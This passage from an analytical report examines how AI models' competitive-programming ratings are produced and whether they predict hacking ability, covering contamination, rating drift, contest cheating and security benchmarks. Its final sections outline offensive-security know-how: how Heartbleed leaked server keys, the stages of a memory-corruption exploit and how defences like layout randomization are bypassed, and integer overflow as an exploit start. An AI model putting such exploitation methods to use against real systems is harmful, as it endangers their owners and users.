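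Changing the test protocol can reverse the order of two models. OpenAI reported ratings of 2719 for o4-mini and 2622 for gpt-oss-120b, both with a terminal. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports the opposite order, with gpt-oss-120b at 2320 and o4-mini on high effort at 2266.

### The advantage of answering fast

In a three-hour Codeforces round of the kind developers usually simulate, a solution submitted in the last minute earns about 52% of the problem's full score. In December 2024, after OpenAI announced a rating of 2727 for o3, raoxj calculated how few problems a very fast model would need to solve to earn that rating.

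raoxj looked up the scores of people who had performed at about 2727 in eight recent contests. The calculation then assumed that a model solves problems from easiest to hardest, succeeds on its first submission, and needs less than a minute for each. In one Division 1 round, such a model would reach the required 2,492 points by solving the first two problems and having an 83% chance on the third, which was rated 2100. In the other two rounds restricted to Division 1, it needed a 75% chance on a problem rated 2200 and a 69% chance on one rated 2400. It could fail every harder problem. Adding one failed submission per problem made the necessary chances higher, but the model still didn't need to solve any harder problems.

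The Elo formula can convert this advantage into rating points. A competitor with an 83% chance of solving a problem rated 2100 should have a rating of about 2370. The other two rounds give about 2390 and 2540. Instant answers would therefore add roughly 190 to 350 points at this level. *LiveCodeBench Pro* similarly estimates that "infinite typing speed" adds 200 to 300 points.

The method OpenAI published in February 2025 removes most of this advantage, because its median rule gives o3 a typical human solver's score instead of rewarding its actual speed. o3 also solved problems rated 3100, 3300 and 3400, so its rating did not come only from solving easier problems quickly. raoxj's argument is still a good objection to ratings that assume instant answers, but it does not explain o3's rating.

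OpenAI's rule may even have understated o3's rating, because on an easy problem the median solver is slower than the strong contestants o3 was competing with for rank. OpenAI said that o3 would have been rated higher if its real thinking time had been used, given enough GPUs to run all its attempts in parallel.

The same median rule could give a slower model too high a rating, because a solution earns the same score whether it took two minutes or three hours. At 50 tokens per second, an answer that filled DeepSeek's 384,000-token window would take more than two hours, about the length of a contest. DeepSeek used this rule for V4, so V4's rating does not show whether the model could have finished in time.

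In *CODEELO*, Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) allow eight attempts and treat every solution as if it arrived in the first minute. They justify the timing assumption by saying that models answer much faster than people. That was reasonable for most of the models they tested, but it is doubtful for models that reason at great length. AlphaCode's developers were more careful in 2022, when they simulated a time penalty and also reported results for no delay and for the longest possible delay. *Solvita* ranks its system by problems solved and penalties, and uses the time of the last correct submission only to break ties. *LiveCodeBench Pro* leaves speed out of its formula.

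### What a published rating should disclose

To make a rating interpretable, a developer should state at least:

- how many programs the model wrote for each problem, and how many it could submit
- how the system chose those submissions, and whether the model saw the results of earlier ones
- which tools the model could use
- the effort setting and the token limit
- how the scoring treated time
- the total cost for each problem, including the cost of choosing among candidates

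Yang and colleagues argue for the last item. They count every model call toward the budget, because asking a model to judge its own answers can cost as much as having it write another one. Costs in dollars are also easier to compare than labels such as "High" and "Max", though they change with prices. Security tests need much the same disclosures because their results also depend on budgets.

Published ratings already differ widely on these points:

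| Model and rating | Programs written per problem | Submissions | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, 1238 | up to a million | 10, after filtering and grouping | simulated penalty |
| o3, 2724 | 1,162 | 10, in ranked order | median human score |
| o4-mini-high, 2116 | 1 | 1 | ignored |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, 3206 | 32 | 10, drawn at random | median human score |

V4.1-Flash's rating of 3471 comes without these details, but Yang and colleagues tested the model on their 100 AtCoder problems. It solved 99 with a single attempt each, at an average cost of 1.3 cents, so it doesn't need many attempts at ordinary contest problems. Because it missed only one problem, the test cannot show how much extra attempts add on the very hard problems that separate a rating of 3471 from one of 3000.

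## Could the model have seen the problems before?

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 99 correct answers on 100 AtCoder problems would be much less impressive if the model had trained on the solutions. The same concern applies to nearly every published rating, because developers usually test on past contests whose answers are online. Earlier exposure to old problems added roughly 600 points to GPT-4's rating in 2023. Such exposure can't explain most of the skill of the best systems since 2025, because they have matched or beaten the best human contestants on new problems.

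### How solutions reach a model

When a Codeforces round ends, the site publishes every contestant's code and the tests. Within hours, the problem setters usually post an editorial explaining the intended solutions. Other people then copy solutions to GitHub. A developer who collects web pages a few weeks later will probably pick up some of this material without trying to.

A model that has trained on a problem and its solution may be able to repeat the code from memory. Developers look for exact copies by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. This search misses a problem that someone has translated, retold with a different story or made slightly more general.

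In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such variants in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger data from the earlier stages. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and had another model judge the nearest matches. For 76% of the Codeforces problems, at least one match posed the same task, posed a more general one or supplied the key insight. The best of the text filters that developers commonly use caught 6.5% of these matches, and all the filters together caught 10.9%.

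Whether a variant gives a model an unfair advantage depends on when it appeared. Human contestants practise on old problems, and new problems often reuse old ideas, so a variant older than the test problem is ordinary practice material. A retelling written after the contest is a leak, but the 76% figure doesn't separate these retellings from older variants.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much training on these variants raises scores on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, but not on Codeforces. Training on MuSR variants at a realistic rate raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points on other puzzles from the same set, while scores on a related test mostly stayed flat. If contests work the same way, part of a rating reflects familiarity with the style of contest problems, which is useful in the next contest but perhaps not in hacking. Gains on code may transfer more broadly, since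 training on variants of basic Python exercises also improved results on a similar coding test.

A model can also find a solution during the test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* points out that using recent problems doesn't prevent this if the model has web search, because it can look up the editorial.

### The cliff in GPT-4's results

As soon as GPT-4 came out, people suspected that it had already seen some Codeforces problems. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, cites an informal test that Horace He ran in March 2023. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten very easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones.

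Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, made the same comparison with almost 5,000 problems. They asked GPT-4 for one program per problem and had Codeforces judge it. OpenAI had given September 2021 as GPT-4's training cut-off, the date at which its training data ends. The model's success rate was fairly steady up to that date and then collapsed:

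| Problem rating | Solved, October 2010 to September 2021 | Solved, October 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| 1200–1600 | 43.7% | 0% |
| 1700–2400 | 11.4% | 0% |

Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain the gap, because each row compares problems with similar ratings. Even with five attempts at each problem, GPT-4 solved only 20% of the easiest new problems, compared with 94% of the easiest old ones.

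The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of this effect in rating points. A competitor who solves 81% of problems rated about 950 should have a rating of about 1200, and one who solves 12% of them should be rated about 600. The lower figure fits GPT-4's results in live rounds much better, since the cf_chat_gpt account's rating never exceeded 797.

Roberts and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of memorization by counting how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub. GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often if they were from before the cut-off, even after adjusting for difficulty. The association disappeared for later problems. If popular problems were simply easier, the association should have continued.

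The association between a problem's GitHub mentions and GPT-4's success was weak on Codeforces, where each step up a logarithmic scale of mentions went with a 4.5% increase in the odds of passing a test case. The increase was 47.8% on Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. A number is probably much easier to memorize than a working program. GPT-4 solved none of the 73 puzzles released after its cut-off.

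### Does the drop persist in reasoning models?

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, show smaller and less consistent drops. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance, uses olympiad and university contest problems from 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Solved, 2024 problems | Solved, 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 35.8% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 25.0% |
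| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 23.4% | 14.3% |

Only 56 of the problems are from 2025, and the comparison does not adjust for difficulty, so a slightly harder set could have caused drops of this size. The calendar years also don't match the models' cut-offs, which *LiveCodeBench Pro* lists as May 2024 for o4-mini-high and January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the 2024 problems were therefore also new to o4-mini-high, which may be why its results fell least.

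Mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all wrote better proofs for olympiad problems from before their cut-offs than for later ones. The difference was largest for Gemini, at 14.4%. But in some competitions the effect was mixed or reversed.

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found no sharp drop in performance by problem year for three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its 322 problems are all interactive, so the result may not hold for ordinary contest problems.

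Neither a drop nor a steady score proves whether a model memorized the older problems. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cut-offs. Four of the five did better on the older of these questions, although they could not have memorized any of the answers. A model knows most about the period just before its cut-off, and that knowledge becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone can never distinguish memorization from legitimate differences in performance like this one.

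Algorithms don't become outdated the way news does, so this effect is probably weaker in contests. But contests change in other ways. Ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* fell on newer rounds, possibly because problem setters had begun to choose problems that are hard for AI. *Test of Time* (2025) found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on problems from after their cut-offs, but not when the problems were reworded. A benchmark with reworded problems could therefore appear uncontaminated even when the original problems do not.

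Zhang and Stadie recommend two better checks: looking for a sudden change exactly at the cut-off, and comparing the model with a second model whose results should change in the same way if neither has memorized anything. For GPT-4, both point towards memorization. Its results collapsed at the cut-off, and Huang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Coder, a later open model, on easy problems from before and after September 2021. DeepSeek-Coder's results fell from 22.7% to 12.5%, while GPT-4's fell from 73.2% to 11.5%. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek-Coder may also have memorized some of the problems, but changes in the problems alone are very unlikely to have caused such different drops.

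### Keeping test problems new

The easiest control is to test only on problems published after the model's training cut-off. DeepSeek used contests from 2025 to rate V4, and Google did the same for Gemini 3 Deep Think. This control can fail because later stages of training can add material from after the cut-off. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of such data.

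An embedding search catches variants of a problem that text filters miss, but outsiders can't run one for most models because few developers publish their training data. Even with the data, the search needs a judge to decide which results are real matches. The judge that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed about 30% of the Codeforces matches in which the training example covered only part of the problem or a more general version of it.

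*LiveCodeBench Pro* collects problems while contests are still running, before accepted solutions, editorials or discussions appear online. This keeps that material out of the training data of models that already exist. The training data of a model built a year later may include all of those solutions, so the benchmark needs new problems for each generation of models.

The strongest control is to enter a live contest without internet access, since the solutions are not public until the contest ends.

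### Results from live contests

At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and it needed nine submissions for the hardest. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, and OpenAI had not trained either specifically for the ICPC. It could run code but had no internet access.

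An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that this would have ranked it second among the 139 teams. Within half an hour, it solved a problem that no university team solved, which involved filling reservoirs through a network of ducts.

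The best live result from 2026 comes from NVIDIA's system, described by Ginsburg, which scored 535.4 points on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics. NVIDIA's team ran the system before the organisers released the problems to the public. Xu Qiwen of China, the overall champion according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026), scored about 37 points fewer.

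An earlier version had scored 502 on the 2025 olympiad, whose problems the team had kept out of its own training data. The 2026 problems were new and seem to have been harder for people (the gold medal cutoff fell from 438 points to 361), yet the system's score rose. The team had adapted the system in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. But a system that depended on remembered solutions should have done much worse in 2026.

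Live entries still require some trust in the developer. The ICPC confirmed that Google's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them. NVIDIA's run was unofficial, and the olympiad did not supervise it. The contests are also short, with 12 problems at the ICPC finals and six at the olympiad, and neither produces a Codeforces rating. The results are convincing evidence that the best AI systems can compete with the best human contestants, but they can't show whether DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which entered neither contest, should be rated 3471 or 3300.

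### Contamination in security tests

Public answers are a problem for security tests too. After a CTF, contestants often publish write-ups that explain how they obtained each flag. Databases describe known vulnerabilities, and patches show which lines of code were wrong. A model may have trained on this material or may find it by searching the web during the test. Studies that measure the effect as directly as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-4 are harder to find for security, so it is difficult to say how much of a given score comes from earlier exposure.

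Memory is also more useful in security than in contests, because a published exploit is useful against any company that has not installed the patch, while the solution to an old contest problem is of little use in the next contest. A contaminated security test may therefore greatly overstate a model's ability to find new flaws while fairly measuring what it could do to an outdated server. A remembered flag is an exception, because it lets a model pass a CTF task without breaking into anything. Changing the flag prevents this, though the model may still remember the method.

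Security researchers can also have a model look for flaws that nobody has found yet, a control that contests lack. If the model finds a previously unknown vulnerability, it can't have copied the answer from a write-up, a database or a patch. A tester can confirm the find by triggering the flaw. Contest setters have to write a solution before the contest begins, and the problem stays new for only a few hours. A flaw in real software can go unnoticed for years, and researchers can look for one at any time. A new flaw may closely resemble an old one, but human researchers also find flaws by looking for familiar mistakes.

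Discovering new flaws can prove that a model has the skill, but it doesn't provide a success rate to compare with a contest rating, because nobody knows how many flaws a program contains. A model that finds three may have found nearly all of them or a small fraction, and one that finds none may have searched a program that has none.

### The effect on comparisons

Contamination can distort a comparison between contest ratings and security scores in either direction. If the contest problems are old and the security tasks are new, a model will look stronger at contests relative to security than it is. Old security tasks can hide a weakness in security. If both tests are contaminated, models that have memorized more of the web will tend to score higher on both, so ratings and security scores could rise together even without any shared skill.

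In 2023, a rating based on old problems could be off by about 600 points, enough to make it useless for comparison with hacking ability. Live contest results since then make errors that large unlikely for the best systems, so if a top-rated model is weak at hacking, contamination of its contest results is probably not the main reason. Contamination could still change the order of models with similar ratings. Scores on security tests built on published flaws are more uncertain, because there is no similar series of live results to check them against. The fairest comparison would be between a model's live contest results and its record of finding new vulnerabilities, with the same tools and a similar budget for both.

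## Does the same rating mean the same thing from year to year?

The same rating doesn't mean exactly the same thing from year to year, because a Codeforces rating compares a competitor with the people in the rating pool at the time. Its meaning shifts as people join, leave, improve or secretly use AI. This drift is probably small next to the rise of more than 3,000 points in AI models' ratings since GPT-4. Above about 3400, however, a model's rating depends on a handful of people and a few very hard problems.

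If Codeforces added 100 points to everyone's rating overnight, a model rated against those people the next day would get a rating 100 points higher, even though neither their skill nor the model's had changed.

### How new accounts move the scale

Until May 2020, a new account started at 1500. Most beginners are weaker than that, so their ratings fell, and other contestants gained many of the points they lost. Those points stayed in the system when a beginner quit. Mirzayanov lowered the starting value to 1400, partly so that new accounts would add fewer points to the system and partly to discourage people from opening a fresh account after a few bad rounds.

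Since that change, Codeforces has displayed a new account's rating as 0 while still using 1400 in its calculations. It closes the gap over six rounds by adding 500, 350, 250, 150, 100 and 50 points to the displayed rating. After one round, a newcomer's displayed rating is therefore 900 points below the one Codeforces uses. Mirzayanov thought it was probably a good idea to publish the hidden ratings in the site's data feed, but users were still asking for them more than three years later.

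A developer who used displayed ratings would treat newcomers as much weaker than Codeforces does, which would make a model's rating too low in rounds for beginners. The error would be small in Division 1 because few newcomers can enter it.

AtCoder has moved its starting value in the other direction, from 800 to 1200. According to *Updating the Internal Rating for First-Time Participants*, it made the change because it believes newcomers have become stronger since it last set the value six years earlier.

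### Contestants who secretly use AI

The Codeforces ban on AI in rated rounds has exceptions. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024) lets contestants use AI to translate a problem statement directly, complete minor pieces of code and write simple boilerplate. They may not give a model any part of a problem in order to get a solution, or ask it why the judge rejected their program.

The site's main evidence of cheating is two contestants submitting matching code that was not online before the round. Comparing code can't catch someone who takes an idea from a model and writes the code themselves. When a user raised a similar worry, Mirzayanov replied that the site also can't tell whether a contestant is working alone or with a large team.

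*FAIR* (2025), a study of AI in programming contests, analyzed the logs of rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025. The rate of official sanctions stayed stable, while behavior that suggested AI assistance became more common. Sanctions are therefore a poor measure of how many people cheat.

Individual rounds give a rough idea of the scale:

- chenhongrui (2025), in *A Concern Regarding AI*, reported that seven of the top ten in a Division 2 round had used AI to cheat.
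- After the Good Bye 2025 round, ink65536 rose from 3141st to 3017th place when Codeforces removed people higher up, which means that it removed about 4% of them. Another contestant rose from 604th to 568th, or about 6%. Some of those removed may have copied from other people rather than used AI.
- After a Division 1 round, DNR wrote that AI cheaters had now beaten tourist in two such rounds in a row.

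A contestant who cheats by using AI takes rating points from honest contestants while the cheater's rating is still climbing. The honest contestants' ratings then understate their skill, so a model that performs as well as they do gets a lower rating than it would have before. Codeforces can limit this by deleting the results of the cheaters it catches. Once an undetected cheater's rating matches the AI's ability, the cheater no longer distorts the scale in this way, but a model tested against "human" contestants is then partly being tested against another AI model.

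Secret AI use can also distort problem ratings. In Global Round 29, in autumn 2025, problem G was worth 4,500 points and F 3,000, yet more people solved G. Um_nik, a leading contestant who coordinated the round, blamed cheaters with language models. Many honest contestants saw how many people had solved G and skipped F to try G. Removing the cheaters afterwards can correct the number of solutions to G, but it can't show how many honest contestants would have solved F if they hadn't skipped it.

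AtCoder responded in October 2025 by extending its AI restrictions to its hardest regular contests. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, from August 2026, sets out a plan for separate "Human Only" and "With AI" divisions in short heuristic contests, in which people compete to find the best approximate answer. Results from the human division will be a better measure of human skill only if participants follow the rules.

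### Has the scale inflated or deflated?

Careful measurements of rating drift on Codeforces in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In 2024, a commenter on Um_nik's blog complained that solving three problems in a Division 2 round had meant about 2,000th place and a gain of 100 points a year earlier, but now meant about 4,000th place and a lower rating. The commenter blamed cheating, but easier problems could have had the same effect.

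The lists of top contestants changed a lot in individual names and little in overall level. The comparison below uses the ranking shown beside *Why did Codeforces change the initial rating from 1500 to 0?*, a question from January 2025, and a copy of the Codeforces ranking from May 26, 2026:

| | January 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First place | jiangly, 3977 | Benq, 3792 |
| Tenth place | heuristica, 3358 | Um_nik, 3376 |
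| Average of the top ten | 3572 | 3532 |
| tourist | 3815 (2nd) | 3428 (8th) |
| Where a rating of 3471 would rank | 8th | 7th |

The average rating on the list fell by only 40 points between January 2025 and May 2026, and a rating of 3471 would have ranked almost the same on both dates. A model rated 3600 would have been well below the competitor tourist in 2025 and well above him in 2026. Only three people appear on both lists, so the small fall in the average may reflect changes in who was on the list rather than rating deflation.

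Human ratings alone can't show whether the same rating reflects the same skill from year to year, because they would not change if everyone became equally better at programming. Measuring how the skill behind a rating changes requires a competitor whose own skill stays fixed, and an AI model that its developer has stopped updating comes close.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* found that o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high had lower ratings on newer contests, and people's ratings seldom drop that much. The benchmark doesn't use contestants' ranks, so stronger human rivals could not directly explain the drop, and the problems had probably changed.

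### Problems chosen to defeat AI

Some problem setters began to test their ideas on AI models and reject the ones that the models solved. chromate00 described how this worked for Codeforces Round 1000, a Division 2 round in January 2025:

1. The testers gave the draft problems to OpenAI's o1. It solved the third problem but not the first, which would have given cheaters an odd advantage.
2. The setters replaced the third problem with one that o1 failed, and made the old one harder so that they could use it as the fourth.
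3. They replaced other problems that people found too hard for their position, and tested o1 again.
4. In the final set, o1 solved only the first problem. chromate00 estimated its rating in that round at 911, compared with OpenAI's figure of 1673.

chromate00 advised other setters to prefer problems that require several small observations, since strong models usually find the first one or two.

A commenter then reported that o1 had solved the first, fourth and fifth problems, each on its first attempt, and later the third. When someone else used the commenter's prompt for the fifth problem, o1 answered in under ten seconds and failed, whereas the commenter's run had taken more than seven minutes. The figure of 911 is therefore probably due in part to how briefly the model thought, as well as to the choice of problems.

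This kind of selection changes what a problem's rating means for a model. Suppose setters have 20 candidate problems, each of which a person rated 1700 has a 50% chance of solving, and a model solves ten of them. The model's rating should be about 1700. If the setters publish only the ten it failed, those problems will still be rated 1700, because people will solve them at the same rate. But the model will solve none of them, so it will appear far weaker even though it hasn't changed.

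The setters' selection of problems lowers a newer model's rating less if its weaknesses differ from those of the model they used to select them. A rating based on 2025 contests could be too low for one model and about right for another. DeepSeek used 2025 contests to rate V4, while OpenAI's test of o3 ended in August 2024, before some of this selection took place.

It is unclear how often problems were rejected because AI could solve them. In comments on DNR's February 2025 post against AI-resistant problems, testers and authors said they had seen or made many such rejections. One author had given up because newer models meant it took too much effort. djm03178 warned that the practice would leave only a few types of problem. In autumn 2025, Um_nik wrote that no Codeforces rule required problems to resist AI, and that he had never rejected one for failing to.

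### Why one rating can have several percentiles

A percentile depends on who counts as a competitor, though it seems easier to understand than a rating. OpenAI put a rating of 1673 at the 89th percentile, while Quan and colleagues put 1678 at the 93rd in a table from November 2024. In *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution + rating percentiles*, 123gjweq2 (2024) found that 1900 was at the 94th.

123gjweq2 counted 89,352 people who had entered at least six contests, including at least one in the previous six months. Their median rating was 1143, and about 5,400 were rated 1900 or higher. Adding 50,000 newcomers with lower ratings would move 1900 from the 94th percentile to the 96th without any change in skill. Because a newcomer's displayed rating starts so low, including people with one or two contests can raise everyone else's percentile.

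A model's percentile also depends on whether it is ranked by rating or by average performance. On *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of heuristic contest problems, o4-mini-high was in the top 11.8% of people by rating but only the top 22.3% by average performance. The rating formula for those contests rewards high scores without penalizing low ones, so a percentile based on rating hides uneven results. The model did very well about as often as people with similar ratings, but it reached a performance of 1600 on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for those people.

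A rank is clearer than a percentile near the top of the standings. OpenAI ranked o3 among the top 200 active participants, based on both its rating and the share of problems it solved. The best human participants solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered, so they were much stronger than o3.

### Above the best humans

No method based on ranks can give a model a finite rating from a single first place. Combining contests, as OpenAI does, helps only if the model loses to someone in at least one of them.

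Suppose a model entered a contest against only the ten people on the May 2026 list. The expected-rank formula would give these ratings:

| The model's place | Its rating |
|---|---|
| Seventh | about 3450 |
| Third | about 3800 |
| Second | about 3950 |
| First | no finite value |

A developer could calculate a rating for first place by pretending that a fraction of a rival finished ahead. Half a rival gives a rating of about 4090 and a tenth gives about 4380, but the contest result gives no reason to prefer either figure. *Solvita* finds ratings by searching within a fixed interval, so a system that came first would get a rating at or near the upper limit the programmers chose.

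In March 2026, an account that seemed to exist for testing AI models unofficially finished first in a Division 1 round, according to *I guess cheaters are now affecting the top 10 of div 1s* (123gjweq2, 2026). A formula based on ranks would ignore the margin of victory, so it would treat the 37-point win by Ginsburg's olympiad system the same as a one-point win.

*LiveCodeBench Pro*'s method always gives a finite rating, but for a model that solves every problem, the rating depends heavily on the prior. For example, if a model solves 20 out of 20 problems rated 3000 and the prior is centered on 2000, the model's rating is about 3500 when the prior has a spread of 500 points and about 3730 when the spread is 1,000 points.

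Harder problems reduce the influence of the prior, but there are few of them. If five problems rated 3500 decided the result, a model that solved two would be rated about 3430, and one that solved three about 3570. A single problem would change the rating by 140 points, almost nine times the gap between DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gemini 3 Deep Think. These problems' ratings are also uncertain because so few people solve them.

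Comparing models with each other could extend the scale if they are close enough in skill. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, the next-highest Codeforces rating after 3455 is 2512. A model that far behind would have less than a 0.5% chance of finishing ahead, so beating it would add almost no information.

Six people in the May 2026 list are rated above 3471, so DeepSeek's figure is still within the human range. It is reasonable to conclude that the model performs like one of the best contestants on DeepSeek's test. Its exact rank is much less certain. A future rating of 4200 would depend mainly on the developer's method.

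### Old targets in security

Security contests have a similar problem with their rankings. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains that all the contest's finalist teams wanted something done about language models. The organisers considered allowing only free models or banning only agents, but chose a complete ban because it was clearer.

A score on a fixed set of known vulnerabilities does not depend on a rating pool. If a model can exploit 60 out of 100 flaws in old software, a tester who has kept that software can repeat the test on the same targets years later. But the score reveals less over time about the model's ability to attack systems in use, because owners install patches and new defences can block techniques that once worked. A model that still scores 60 may be able to break into far fewer real servers than when the test was new.

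## What does finding and exploiting a vulnerability require that a contest problem does not?

A contest problem comes with a precise description of the task, a guarantee that a solution exists, and a judge that gives a verdict almost immediately. Someone looking for a vulnerability usually has none of these. They have to choose where to look in a large program, work out what the code was supposed to do, get it running, and decide when to give up. Turning a flaw into an exploit requires control over details that contest programmers can mostly ignore, such as memory layout. But finding inputs that a program's author overlooked is useful in both activities. Language models were poor at this in early 2025 and are much better now.

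### Heartbleed, from discovery to exploit

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections. In 2012 OpenSSL gained a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the length of the message it received. An attacker who sent one byte but gave its length as 60,000 would get that byte back, followed by tens of thousands of bytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory.

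The code was public for two years before anyone reported the flaw. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it in 2014 while reviewing OpenSSL's connection code line by line. Other libraries for the same protocol had recently turned out to have serious flaws, so OpenSSL was a sensible place to look, but he had no guarantee of finding anything. Engineers at the security company Codenomicon independently found the same flaw.

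They also had to recognize that the code was wrong. In this case the rule was written down in the heartbeat standard, which requires a computer to discard any message whose stated length is too large. Most functions inside a large program have no such document, so a reader has to infer the rule from names, comments and how other code uses the function.

Ordinary testing could easily miss Heartbleed because the server usually sent its reply and carried on without crashing. Programmers can build software with a memory checker, which stops the program as soon as it reads outside the memory it reserved. In 2015, when the bug was already known, a fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs) combined with such a checker found Heartbleed within hours.

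An attacker couldn't choose which part of memory the server would reveal, so the exploit repeated the request and searched the replies for something valuable, such as a password or the server's private key. An RSA private key depends on two secret prime numbers whose product is public, so one division is enough to check whether a leaked number is one of them. When the web company Cloudflare invited people to steal the key from a test server, the first person to succeed sent at least 2.5 million requests, and the second sent about 100,000.

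The fix was a short check that discards a message if its stated length is too large. Most of the work was in finding the few lines that needed it. A good contest programmer who was shown those lines and told that some input made them read too far would probably have found the flaw in minutes.

### Working without a problem statement

Choosing where to look is a large enough task that some systems give it to a separate agent. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe one such agent in *AgentXploit*. It searches the source code of AI agents for a path from data an attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It has to show that a particular value can travel through the program and reach the operation under the right conditions, which takes more than listing the inputs and dangerous operations. It keeps its evidence in a report outside the model's context, and a second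 agent uses the report to attempt the attack.

On 72 known flaws, this pair succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary coding agent using the same model and a matched number of tokens. How a system organizes its search can therefore make a sizable difference even when the model, and hence its contest rating, is the same.

Missing information can matter even more. In *ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), models attacked 80 simulated systems without seeing their source code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 48.8% of the systems when the instructions explained the weakness and the steps of the attack, but on only 12.5% when it knew just the desired effect, the addresses it could contact and the limits on its actions. The systems, goals and budgets were the same, so the drop came from having to work out what to do. A contest statement defines everything the solver needs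 to reason about, although it doesn't reveal the method either.

Many of the flaws in Miao and colleagues' test come from how programs interact rather than from any single program. In one kind of attack, two web servers that handle the same traffic use different rules for where a request ends, so an attacker can hide a second request inside the first. Each server's behavior may look reasonable on its own. A contest solution is normally one program with one specification, so writing one gives little practice at finding such mismatches.

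Getting vulnerable software to run can be hard even when the flaw is already known. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) collected 403 reported flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each came with an input that was supposed to trigger it and a reference to the patch. After building the old versions and checking the inputs, they kept only 185. For other software, they had to deal with missing components and incompatible build tools. Contest programmers use a standard compiler and rarely need outside code.

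A vulnerability hunter must also accept that there may be no flaw. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict* that finding an input that breaks a program proves the program wrong, but failing to find one doesn't prove it right. They asked models to judge 900 solutions to contest problems, a third of which were correct. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 88% of the incorrect programs but gave the right verdict on only 82% of all programs, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the correct ones.

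A high rate of false alarms would be a serious problem in a real codebase, where most code is correct. If 10 functions out of 1,000 had a flaw and a model wrongly suspected a quarter of the rest, it would raise about 250 false alarms. Requiring an input that demonstrates each suspected flaw would remove most of these false alarms.

### From a flaw to an effect

Wang and colleagues' benchmark starts where discovery ends. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to run code that it should not be able to run. In a typical memory flaw, the attacker begins with something weak, such as the ability to write a few bytes past the end of a buffer, and makes it stronger in stages:

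1. The attacker arranges the program's memory so that something useful, such as the address of another object, lies just past the buffer.
2. Overwriting that address lets the attacker read or change memory elsewhere.
3. The attacker uses this access to redirect the program to instructions of their choice.

Standard defences interrupt this sequence. One places a secret value next to the address a function will return to, and stops the program if that value has changed. Modern systems also randomize the layout of memory, so the attacker may need a second flaw that leaks the contents of memory, as Heartbleed did, to find out where code and data are.

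Contest programmers reason mainly about source code, and a correct program should give the same answers on any computer. An exploit, however, may work on one build of a program and fail on the next because a different compiler placed something elsewhere in memory. Memory checkers are ideal for finding flaws because they stop a program at its first bad access, but this also prevents an attack from going further. Wang and colleagues therefore rebuilt their ordinary programs without them.

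Exploits also take many steps. GPT-5.5's successful attempts averaged 257 model calls and 50 minutes. A model can write a contest solution in a single long answer, so a high rating is little evidence that it can keep track of a plan through hundreds of actions and failures.

### Overlooked cases and worst-case inputs

Integer overflow is a familiar mistake in contests. Suppose a program calculates the size of a list of four-byte items, stores it in a 32-bit variable, and reserves that much memory. For 1,073,741,825 items, the size should be 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the largest number the variable can hold is 4,294,967,295, so the value wraps around to 4. An overflow like this usually causes a wrong answer in a contest, but in a program that opens files from strangers, it can make the program reserve four bytes and then write far more, which may be the start of an exploit.

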